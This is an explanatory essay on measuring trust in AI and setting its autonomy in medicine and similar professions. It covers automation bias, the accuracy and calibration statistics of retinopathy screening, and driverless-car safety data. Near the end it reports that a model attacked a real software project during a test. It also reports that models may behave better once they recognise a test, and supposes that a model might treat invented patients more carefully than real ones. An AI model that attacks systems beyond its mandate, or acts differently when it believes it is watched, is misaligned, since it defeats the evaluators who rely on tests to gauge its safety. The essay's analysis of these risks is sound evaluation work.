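# Measuring Trust in AI and Deciding How Much Autonomy to Give It in Medicine, Law and Similar Professions

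## Trust, reliance, reliability and autonomy

Doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals now work with AI systems that propose diagnoses, draft contracts and recommend drugs. They and their regulators must decide how far to follow these systems' output, and when a system may act without a person checking each case. Research on both questions began with autopilots, control rooms and early computer advisers, decades before current AI. It depends on distinguishing a few words, chiefly trust, reliance, reliability and autonomy, that people do not clearly separate in everyday speech.

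Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a hospital lung specialist who can consult an AI system when deciding whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Suppose he reads the image as clear and the system classifies it as COVID-19. Trust is an attitude, in this case how confident he feels that the system will help him diagnose this patient correctly. Reliance is what he then does, whether he adopts the system's answer, keeps his own, or orders another test first. Reliability is a property of the system, namely how often it classifies images correctly under stated conditions, such as adult patients and this hospital's scanners, regardless of what the specialist feels or does.

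Trust and reliance do not always go together. A doctor may trust a system but ignore it because hospital rules require a second human reading, or distrust it but follow it at night because nobody else is on shift. When deciding, the doctor also does not know which reading is right. Finding out requires a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer, such as a laboratory test that comes back the next day. Ferrario observes that a doctor who already had the result would not need the AI.

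### Trust and its calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give one of the most cited definitions of trust in a machine. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier writers had defined trust variously as a belief, an intention or an act, and Lee and See wanted to end the confusion. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

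Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. A good match on average is not enough, and Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust tracks differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a tool that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A radiologist with high specificity might trust a system on fractures, doubt it on tumours, and reassess it after a software update.

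People base their trust in a system on its track record, some understanding of how it works, and their beliefs about what its designers intended it to do. Trust based on only one of these can be volatile. For example, a doctor who knows only a system's past results has little else to base trust on when it performs badly for a week.

### Origins in aircraft and industrial plant

Accidents drove the early work on trust in automation. Lee and See describe an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, then ran aground. They contrast these accidents with the case of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

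Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the history of appropriate trust back to the computer advisers of the early 1980s, whose users sometimes followed plainly wrong advice. In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed a model of how people's trust in such aids could come to match the aids' quality. Muir and Moray later tested her ideas in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), in which operators ran a simulated plant that they could control by hand or leave to automation. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but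 not to independent components.

The experiments also showed that operators who trusted the automation more watched it less. People automate tasks largely to save attention, but this means they are watching less closely when a good system occasionally fails. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related effect among clinicians, called automation complacency. People are least likely to catch an error when the system has usually been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is ending.

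In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as the neglect of automation that could help. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are frequent when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose ten patients in 10,000 have a disease, and an alarm catches all ten but also goes off for 5% of the healthy. About 500 of its roughly 510 alarms will be false. Staff who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to what they see, but they will miss the ten patients who have the disease. Parasuraman and Riley used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever work remains.

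### How reliance goes wrong

Researchers now mostly describe reliance on AI in terms of over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting advice that is right. The lung specialist over-relied if he followed the system and the laboratory finds no virus, and under-relied if he kept to his own reading and the laboratory finds one. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well by that standard without being able to tell good advice from bad, so some researchers now use ratios that count only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed.

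Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one tendency that produces it. People with this bias favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, or stop looking for such evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define the bias in terms of a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

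*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. If we take the 58.8% and 86.6% figures at face value, and assume the same starting error rate and equally serious errors, the software's benefit and harm would balance if it were right in about 60% of cases. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why judging the harm of automation bias requires knowing the system's reliability.

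Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a preference for a human forecaster over a better algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw or made forecasts learned the true result after each one. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across five studies, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence faster in the algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.

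*Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. This seems to contradict the earlier studies of algorithm aversion, but both results can hold because people in those studies became averse after seeing the algorithm err. A hospital might therefore find that people defer too much to a system when it is introduced and too little after its first conspicuous mistake.

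### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which an AI's decisions take effect without a person's approval. It depends as much on how the software is used as on the software itself. A hospital can use a system as an adviser in the emergency department and let the same system clear routine images by itself elsewhere. Most arrangements in medicine and law fit one of five degrees of autonomy.

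| Degree of autonomy | What the AI does | What the professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Produces a recommendation | Makes the decision, with or without it |
| Approval before each action | Prepares a decision | Approves or refuses it before it takes effect |
| Review of every case afterwards | Decides and acts | Checks each case later and corrects errors where possible |
| Review of a sample | Decides and acts | Checks a share of cases |
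| No routine review | Decides and acts | Sees only cases that the system escalates or that someone complains about |

Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a human professional, and it can be part of any of these arrangements. The largest step is from approval beforehand to review afterwards, because an error can then reach the patient before any person has seen it. How much that matters depends on whether someone can undo the action in time. A clinic can recall a patient wrongly told that a scan was normal, but it cannot take back a dose. Reviewing only a sample of decisions reduces the protection further. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously wrong and reviewers check 5% of cases, they will see such an error about once in every 20,000 decisions the AI makes.

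Automation researchers have long graded systems this way. For example, Idaho National Laboratory compared manual, intermediate, adaptable and automatic control in a simplified plant simulation with varying faults. Regulators can also move a single system from one degree of autonomy to the next, as Utah is doing with AI prescription renewals.

An AI system's autonomy in practice may differ from its autonomy on paper. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions the usual description of medical AI as something that advises professionals, who then decide. It gives the hypothetical example of a junior doctor in a crowded emergency department, assessing a patient with chest pain, whose guideline tells her to consult an AI adviser. Workload, time pressure and confidence in the system all make automation bias more likely. If she almost never departs from the advice, the system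 is in effect deciding.

### What is different about licensed professions

When a doctor or lawyer trusts a faulty system, the harm falls mainly on the patient or client, whereas a pilot who trusts a faulty autopilot is also in danger. Doctors and lawyers owe a legal duty of care, which requires them to show the skill of a competent member of their profession, and following a machine does not by itself discharge that duty. They are also partly liable as individuals, since the licensing body can suspend them even where a hospital or firm pays the damages. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats automation bias as an improper transfer of responsibility from the psychologist's judgement to the system. Fear of blame may lead professionals to rely on a system too much or too little, since they can expect to be questioned both for overruling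 a system that was right and for following one that was wrong.

Clients usually cannot judge the quality of the service they receive. A patient can tell whether the doctor listened but can seldom tell whether the diagnosis was sound. People therefore trust the professional role. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the profession's education and regulation rather than any one engineer's ability. An AI system has not had a professional's education, so a patient's trust in it probably rests, for now, on the professional or institution that uses it.

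Errors can also take years to surface, and some never do. A missed tumour may be discovered after two years, and a badly drafted will when the client dies. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, with needless heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners following in 10%. If a patient takes an unnecessary blood thinner and doesn't bleed, the doctor has no reason to doubt the computer. In the opening stage of their first study, Dietvorst and colleagues gave three of the four groups the true answer immediately after each of 15 forecasts. Many professionals get no such feedback, so experience alone may never calibrate their trust, and someone has to measure the system's reliability separately.

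### Whether trust is the right thing to study

Many philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier thought it was the trusted person's good will, while others have proposed a moral commitment or obligation. On the usual view, AI systems have no good will and make no commitments, so Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley, among others, conclude that people can rely on them but cannot trust them.

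Ferrario instead treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that belongs to it, which rises as monitoring falls and as the expected gain from relying grows. In his example, a lung specialist follows the AI in the right cases, but only after rereading its documentation, interrupting colleagues for second opinions and having an engineer build him a special interface. The colleagues do equally well with far less checking, and on this account that is what trusting the system more means. The proposal is practical because researchers can time and count monitoring. It also fits decisions about autonomy, since moving from approving each case to reviewing a sample reduces monitoring.

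The drawback is that any reliance must then involve some trust. This is hard to reconcile with the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), who rated AI low on trust but relied on it heavily. One called it "terrible at math", and another said it was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning. Convenience explains their behaviour better than trust does. Mehrotra and colleagues report a similar gap in a 1994 experiment, in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and they reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance directly. Twenty of those studies tested novices, so it is still unclear how well the measures work for practising professionals.

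Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that focusing on trust hinders good decisions. Calibrating trust suits "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and right answer can all be defined, but is poorly suited to problems with unsettled goals. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool for help. The tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. An experiment that measured only whether people follow correct recommendations would count this as a success. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out what they are deciding, and whether to wait, turn back or ask someone experienced.

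This objection applies to appropriate reliance as much as to trust, because both need a right answer to score against. In medicine it applies to some problems but not others, and both kinds can arise in one consultation. A laboratory can determine whether an X-ray shows COVID-19, but not whether a frail patient of 88 should go on a ventilator. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems and do not call trust irrelevant.

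Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) make a psychological case for keeping the concept of trust in AI. Their paper, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, allows that "trust in AI" may strictly be a conceptual mistake but calls it "pragmatically indispensable". People treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People also care whether a system seems ethical and sincere, so their trust covers more than accuracy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) links honesty to trust rather than to mere reliance. On that view, discarding the concept of trust would remove one way of asking whether a chatbot is honest with patients.

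Everett and colleagues also take the critics' worries seriously. The phrase "trustworthy AI", which *Keep Trusting* places at the centre of European Union policy, can let companies signal responsibility without accepting binding duties, and it can shift attention from developers' responsibility to the system's. Both are reasons to be careful with the word. When professionals see each output, researchers can record case by case whether they rely on it, and in that setting Ferrario's order of priority looks right. Patients whose clinic runs AI in the background don't accept or reject outputs. They decide only whether to consent, how much to disclose and whether to come back, so researchers have much less to count and learn mostly what these patients think of the system.

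## Testing how reliable the system is at a defined task

People can match their trust in a system to its reliability only if someone has measured that reliability, and measuring it starts with a written specification of the task. The specification states which decision the system makes, for which patients or clients, from which inputs, which errors count as serious, and which cases the system must escalate. Without these details, a claim such as "95% accurate" has no definite meaning, because the same software can score 95% on one group of patients and 70% on another.

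### Specifying the task

A well-documented example is IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis with no clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) defines its task narrowly. The system must determine whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), in at least one eye. The patients are people aged 22 or over who have diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Clinic staff with four hours' training take two photographs of each eye. The system then reports disease, no disease,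 or images too poor to judge. A clinic would send the patient to an eye specialist unless it reports no disease.

A negative result from IDx-DR covers only the task specified for the software. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR flagged only five of them. The software does not test for glaucoma, so missing the other six was not an error at its specified task, but a patient who hears that the eye test was normal may not realize that it did not cover glaucoma.

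A system's score can change depending on which errors count as serious. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients a Google and Verily system had screened. The sample included 146 people with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. The system graded four of them too low, as moderate, but that was still enough for a referral, so all 146 were due to see a specialist. Those four cases count as errors if the task is to grade severity, but not if it is to decide whom to refer.

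Combining results for different conditions can hide a serious weakness in detecting one of them. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that a system in an Indian public clinic detected 99.6% of retinopathy cases but only 26.5% of cases of macular oedema, which also threatens sight.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when a condition is rare. About 3.7% of the patients with readable photographs in the Indian sample had severe or proliferative retinopathy, so a program that cleared everybody would have been right about 96.3% of the time. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Brant and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of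 96.4%.

When the system flags someone, a doctor needs to know how likely that patient is to have the disease. This depends on the two rates and on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. The table applies the Indian system's two rates to 10,000 people at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who have the disease |
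|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 3 | 356 | 21% |
| 3.7% | 359 | 11 | 347 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,940 | 60 | 288 | 87% |

The middle row corresponds to the Indian sample, where Brant and colleagues found that 50.7% of flagged patients had the disease. If a hospital tried the software in a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, and then moved it to general screening, most alarms would be false even though the software had not changed. An all-clear is less reassuring where the disease is more common. About one cleared patient in 3,200 has the disease at 1% prevalence, compared with about one in 130 at 20%.

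Many systems produce a score, and lowering the threshold for referral finds more true cases but also causes more false alarms. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared thresholds at a German diabetes hospital for RetCAD, a system that scores retinopathy from 0 to 5. At the manufacturer's threshold, RetCAD found 70% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94% of the rest (its specificity). When the researchers referred everyone who scored above 0.1, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity fell to 69%. They chose and evaluated the new threshold on the same patients, so another hospital should expect somewhat worse results unless tests on its own patients show otherwise.

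### Confidence calibration and escalation

Some systems state how likely their answer is to be right. Confidence calibration is how closely those stated probabilities match how often the system is right. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, says vendors should demonstrate calibration before a health system deploys their product. Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They group cases by stated probability, calculate the share the system got right in each group, and plot that share against the stated probability. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

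| Stated confidence | Cases | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% |

This system is overconfident in every group. Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 3.9 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome of each case, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better, and this system scores about 0.080.

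A system can have no calibration error and still be useless. Suppose a program gave every patient in the Indian sample a 3.7% chance of severe disease. This would match the actual rate exactly but would not help anyone find cases. The Brier score also depends on how well a program distinguishes patients who have the disease from those who don't, but because severe disease is rare, even this program would score 0.036, which looks excellent. Analysts should therefore compare a program's Brier score with the score it would get by always predicting the prevalence. Kelly also notes that most of these measures have no accepted pass mark.

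Stated confidence is useful mainly because it lets a system escalate its doubtful cases. If the invented system decides all 1,000 cases, it is right in 89.4% of them. If it escalates the 100 cases in the lowest group, its coverage (the share of cases it decides) falls to 90%, and its accuracy on the cases it decides rises to 93.2%. If it also escalates the middle group, coverage falls to 70% and accuracy rises to 97%. The 300 escalated cases are likely to be harder than average for the people who receive them. The system was 99% sure in all 21 cases it still gets wrong, so escalating on confidence will not catch those errors.

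IDx-DR escalates cases when the photographs are too poor. Poschkamp and colleagues tested it on 1,716 patients at the German hospital without dilating their pupils. Staff could not get a full set of photographs for 133 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 438, so a third of patients received no result. IDx-DR found 90% of those with more than mild retinopathy among patients who received a result, but 53% among all patients.

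The fairer figure depends on what happens to patients without a result. In the study, 313 patients had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR flagged 165 of them, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. Screening would find 295 of the 313 (94%) if every patient without a result then saw an ophthalmologist, but only 165 (53%) if none did. Many studies leave this out by reporting accuracy only on readable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies of retinopathy screening had excluded unreadable images from their results.

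### How many error-free cases are enough

Serious errors are often so rare that a test finds none, which is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, let p be the probability of an error in each case, so that the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, because a system with any higher rate would have made at least one error more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

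A run of 250 error-free cases rules out only error rates above 1.2%. At that error rate, a service that made 100,000 decisions a year would make 1,200 errors. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases if none contains an error, and about 4,700 if one does.

In the trial of IDx-DR, the software flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy. With so few cases, its true miss rate could have been as high as 17%. The system in the Indian study missed no referrals among 146 severe cases, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 2%.

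The rule assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle later. Three thousand photographs of 300 patients count as fewer than 3,000 independent cases. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, so error-free cases from an older version are weaker evidence about the current one.

The rule requires a great deal of testing when the worst outcome is very rare, as it is with driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from a US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

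Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of the roughly 58 expected from its benchmark. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Evidence about less severe crashes built up sooner because they are more frequent. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so these figures cannot be used to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths alone.

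The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own count of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while the companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. To make the comparison fairer, IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though Waymo's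 later and larger count there shows 84% fewer injury crashes. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

A system's average performance can be good but leave out a dangerous condition. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, six days after three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. It said the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the state called its freeway service an "imminent hazard". The human benchmark behind Waymo's safety figures excludes freeways, so those figures were not evidence about how its cars handle freeway construction closures. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software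 has kept changing while the miles accumulated.

### Why agreement with a professional is not accuracy

How often an AI agrees with professionals is a poor measure of its error rate, because professionals also make mistakes and the AI may or may not share them. Evaluators are still tempted to treat a professional's decision as the right answer, because a wrong diagnosis is often harder to notice than a crash.

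For a yes/no decision, the limits on the AI's error rate are easy to work out. Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge 1,000 cases. The doctor is wrong in 50 and the two disagree in 40, so the agreement rate is 96%. Whenever they disagree, exactly one is wrong. In the best case for the AI, the doctor is wrong in all 40 disagreements, and the AI shares only the doctor's other ten errors. In the worst case, the AI is wrong in all 40 disagreements and repeats all 50 of the doctor's errors. Its error rate could therefore be from 1% to 9%.

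Let h be the human's error rate, d the share of cases in which the human and the AI disagree, and b the share in which both are wrong. The human alone is wrong in h − b of cases, so the AI alone is wrong in the remaining disagreements, d − (h − b). Adding the cases in which both are wrong gives the AI's error rate, d − h + 2b. The value of b is at least zero or h − d, whichever is larger, and at most h, so the AI's error rate lies between |h − d| and h + d (provided that h + d is no more than 100%). If the two always agree (d = 0), we can conclude only that the AI is wrong as often as the human.

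Evaluators can learn more at modest cost by getting a reference standard for only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree. If the AI is right in 25 of the 40 and the doctor in 15, the AI made ten fewer errors. Errors they share do not affect this difference, but they remain undetected, so the evaluators still would not know the error rate of either.

The problem is large in retinopathy screening. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that a careful reading of photographs revealed. If a perfect system were scored against an ophthalmologist who found a third of cases and raised no false alarms, two-thirds of its correct detections would count as false alarms.

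Even a careful reference standard can favour humans over the AI. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested eight systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, treating the screening programme's final human grade as correct. Up to three people may grade a patient's images, but a second grader checks only 10% of the cases in which the first sees no retinopathy. If the first grader missed retinopathy that the AI detected, the AI would usually be marked wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the comparison in favour of the first human grader.

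Different grading criteria can also produce different scores from the same images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another.

### The IDx-DR trial and later results

The trial that led to the FDA's authorisation dealt with several of these problems in advance. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the images and results from the company until the data were final. Specialist photographers used a different camera to take a second set of images with a wider field of view, and also took scans of retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin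 graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output.

The researchers also fixed the pass mark before they saw any results. The trial would succeed if it could statistically rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The targets they had discussed with the FDA were higher, at 85% and 82.5%. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild disease and usable results. The estimated sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%), and the specificity was 90.7%. Because the interval extends below 85%, the trial established that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the system as having exceeded the 85% target, which is true only of the estimate.

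The clinics also obtained a result for 96% of participants who had a reference grade, partly by retaking photographs and by dilating the pupils of nearly a quarter of participants. Ten of the 33 for whom IDx-DR still gave no result had the disease, so this group was at least as likely to be ill as the rest.

Later use in Germany shows how much the result depended on those steps. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at the same hospital as Poschkamp and colleagues' study and over an overlapping period, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Staff did not dilate pupils, because dilation can in rare cases trigger acute glaucoma, and they could not retake images the software had rejected. Only 63% of patients got a result. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination through dilated pupils, IDx-DR overestimated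 severity in 41% of the patients who got a result and underestimated it in 4.8%. Overestimating is the safer error in screening, though it sends some people to a specialist needlessly.

Image quality also depended on who operated the camera. One nurse got no image from 16% of her patients, while another got none from 3% of hers. A medical student's share of unreadable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. Part of the software's apparent reliability therefore depends on the clinic, and buying IDx-DR does not guarantee that a hospital will match the trial's results.

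In Poschkamp and colleagues' German study, IDx-DR detected more cases than ophthalmologists who looked only at the photographs. The software found 90% of the cases that a full examination revealed and the ophthalmologists found 78%, each on the images they could read. The ophthalmologists raised far fewer false alarms, with a specificity of 99% against 83% for IDx-DR. The German study's reference standard was one ophthalmologist's examination, whereas the trial used a panel of readers, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

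### Subgroups and changed populations

An overall figure can also hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Unlike most studies, the London study was large enough to check for this. The eight systems found between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative retinopathy, and each did about equally well across ages, sexes, ethnic groups and levels of deprivation. But among people with no retinopathy, the share flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% depending on the system, and a single system's rate could differ by as much as 44 percentage points between groups. In London, people would grade every image that the AI flagged, so false alarms would mainly take up staff time, but if a system referred patients directly, false alarms would burden patients with unnecessary referrals.

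Rudnicka and colleagues chose a sample of about 200,000 visits so that they could measure how well proliferative retinopathy was detected in each of the three main ethnic groups with nearly equal precision. The rule of three, applied to each group separately, helps explain why subgroup tests need so many people. To rule out a miss rate above 1% in one ethnic group, evaluators need about 300 people from that group who have the disease, and no misses. If one person in 100 has it, they must screen about 30,000 people from that group. Few hospitals could do this alone, so subgroup results from small studies are often too imprecise to be reassuring.

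Human performance varies between groups as well. The first human graders in two London programmes caught 99.4% of active proliferative disease in people under 30 but 91.7% in those aged 75 or over. An AI that does worse on older patients than on younger ones may still do better on older patients than the person it would replace.

A system can be equally accurate across groups and still escalate cases from some groups more often. In the Indian sample, the system could not read the images of 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. In Germany, patients who got a result from IDx-DR were 46 years old on average, while those with unreadable images were 61. If travelling to a specialist is difficult, the burden of these referrals falls mostly on older patients.

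A new hospital may differ from the test population in ways that nobody thought to record, such as its scanners or referral habits. Kelly argues that a system should report lower confidence when its inputs differ from its training data. Evaluators can check this before deployment by giving the system images from an unfamiliar camera, or deliberately degraded ones, and seeing whether it escalates more of them. If its confidence stays high while its accuracy falls, escalation will not catch its mistakes, which makes it more dangerous than a system that is merely less accurate.

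### From benchmarks to randomised trials

Evaluators have several ways of running a test, and the more realistic ones usually cost more.

| Type of test | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The system answers a fixed set of past cases with known answers | The cases may be tidier than real ones, or already in the system's training data |
| Simulated cases | Testers write cases, including rare and dangerous ones | The result depends on how realistic the cases are |
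| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases, but staff do not see its output | It does not reveal how staff or patients would respond |
| Randomised trial | Researchers assign patients or clinics at random to care with or without the system | It is slow, and the software may change before it ends |

Benchmarks are good for comparing products. The London study was in effect a very large benchmark, in which researchers ran all eight systems on stored images that no vendor had used for training. But results on stored cases often overstate how well a system performs in practice. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points above its result in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to less practised photographers, less selected patients and a stricter reference standard.

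Simulated cases are the practical way to test how a system handles emergencies that might not occur in thousands of ordinary consultations. A dangerous drug interaction can appear in 300 invented cases within an afternoon. If the system handles all of them correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, but only for cases like the invented ones. A silent trial, in which staff treat patients according to their own judgement, then exposes the system to the missing records and bad photographs of ordinary work without putting patients at risk. Unless someone arranges a separate reference standard for the right answer, the trial measures only how often the system agrees with the staff.

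None of the first three methods shows whether patients end up better off. A system might find more disease without preventing any blindness if the patients it flags never reach a specialist. Retinopathy screening is one of the most studied uses of medical AI, yet *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence for it comes from accuracy studies rather than trials of patient outcomes.

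An evidence review in March 2026 led to a similar judgement in Britain. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) reports that some systems met the criteria for accuracy, but the evidence did not meet those for clinical effectiveness or cost-effectiveness. The reviewers found 72 articles on accuracy, 11 on wider clinical effects and no relevant British study of cost. They suggested that the National Health Service try the systems that match the people who do the first grading. This seems reasonable, since more accuracy studies would not supply the missing evidence.

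Systems built on large language models are also harder to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a cybersecurity test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Newer models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour may be genuine, or it may partly depend on noticing the test.

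A model that reads a patient's messages and decides what to do may behave differently in a test if the patient is recognisably invented. This hardly matters for software that only classifies photographs. Evaluators can make simulated cases more lifelike and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour in a silent trial, where the patients are real. If the model is noticeably more careful with the invented patients, its score on them overstates how safely it will behave in the clinic.

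## Asking professionals and the public how far they trust AI

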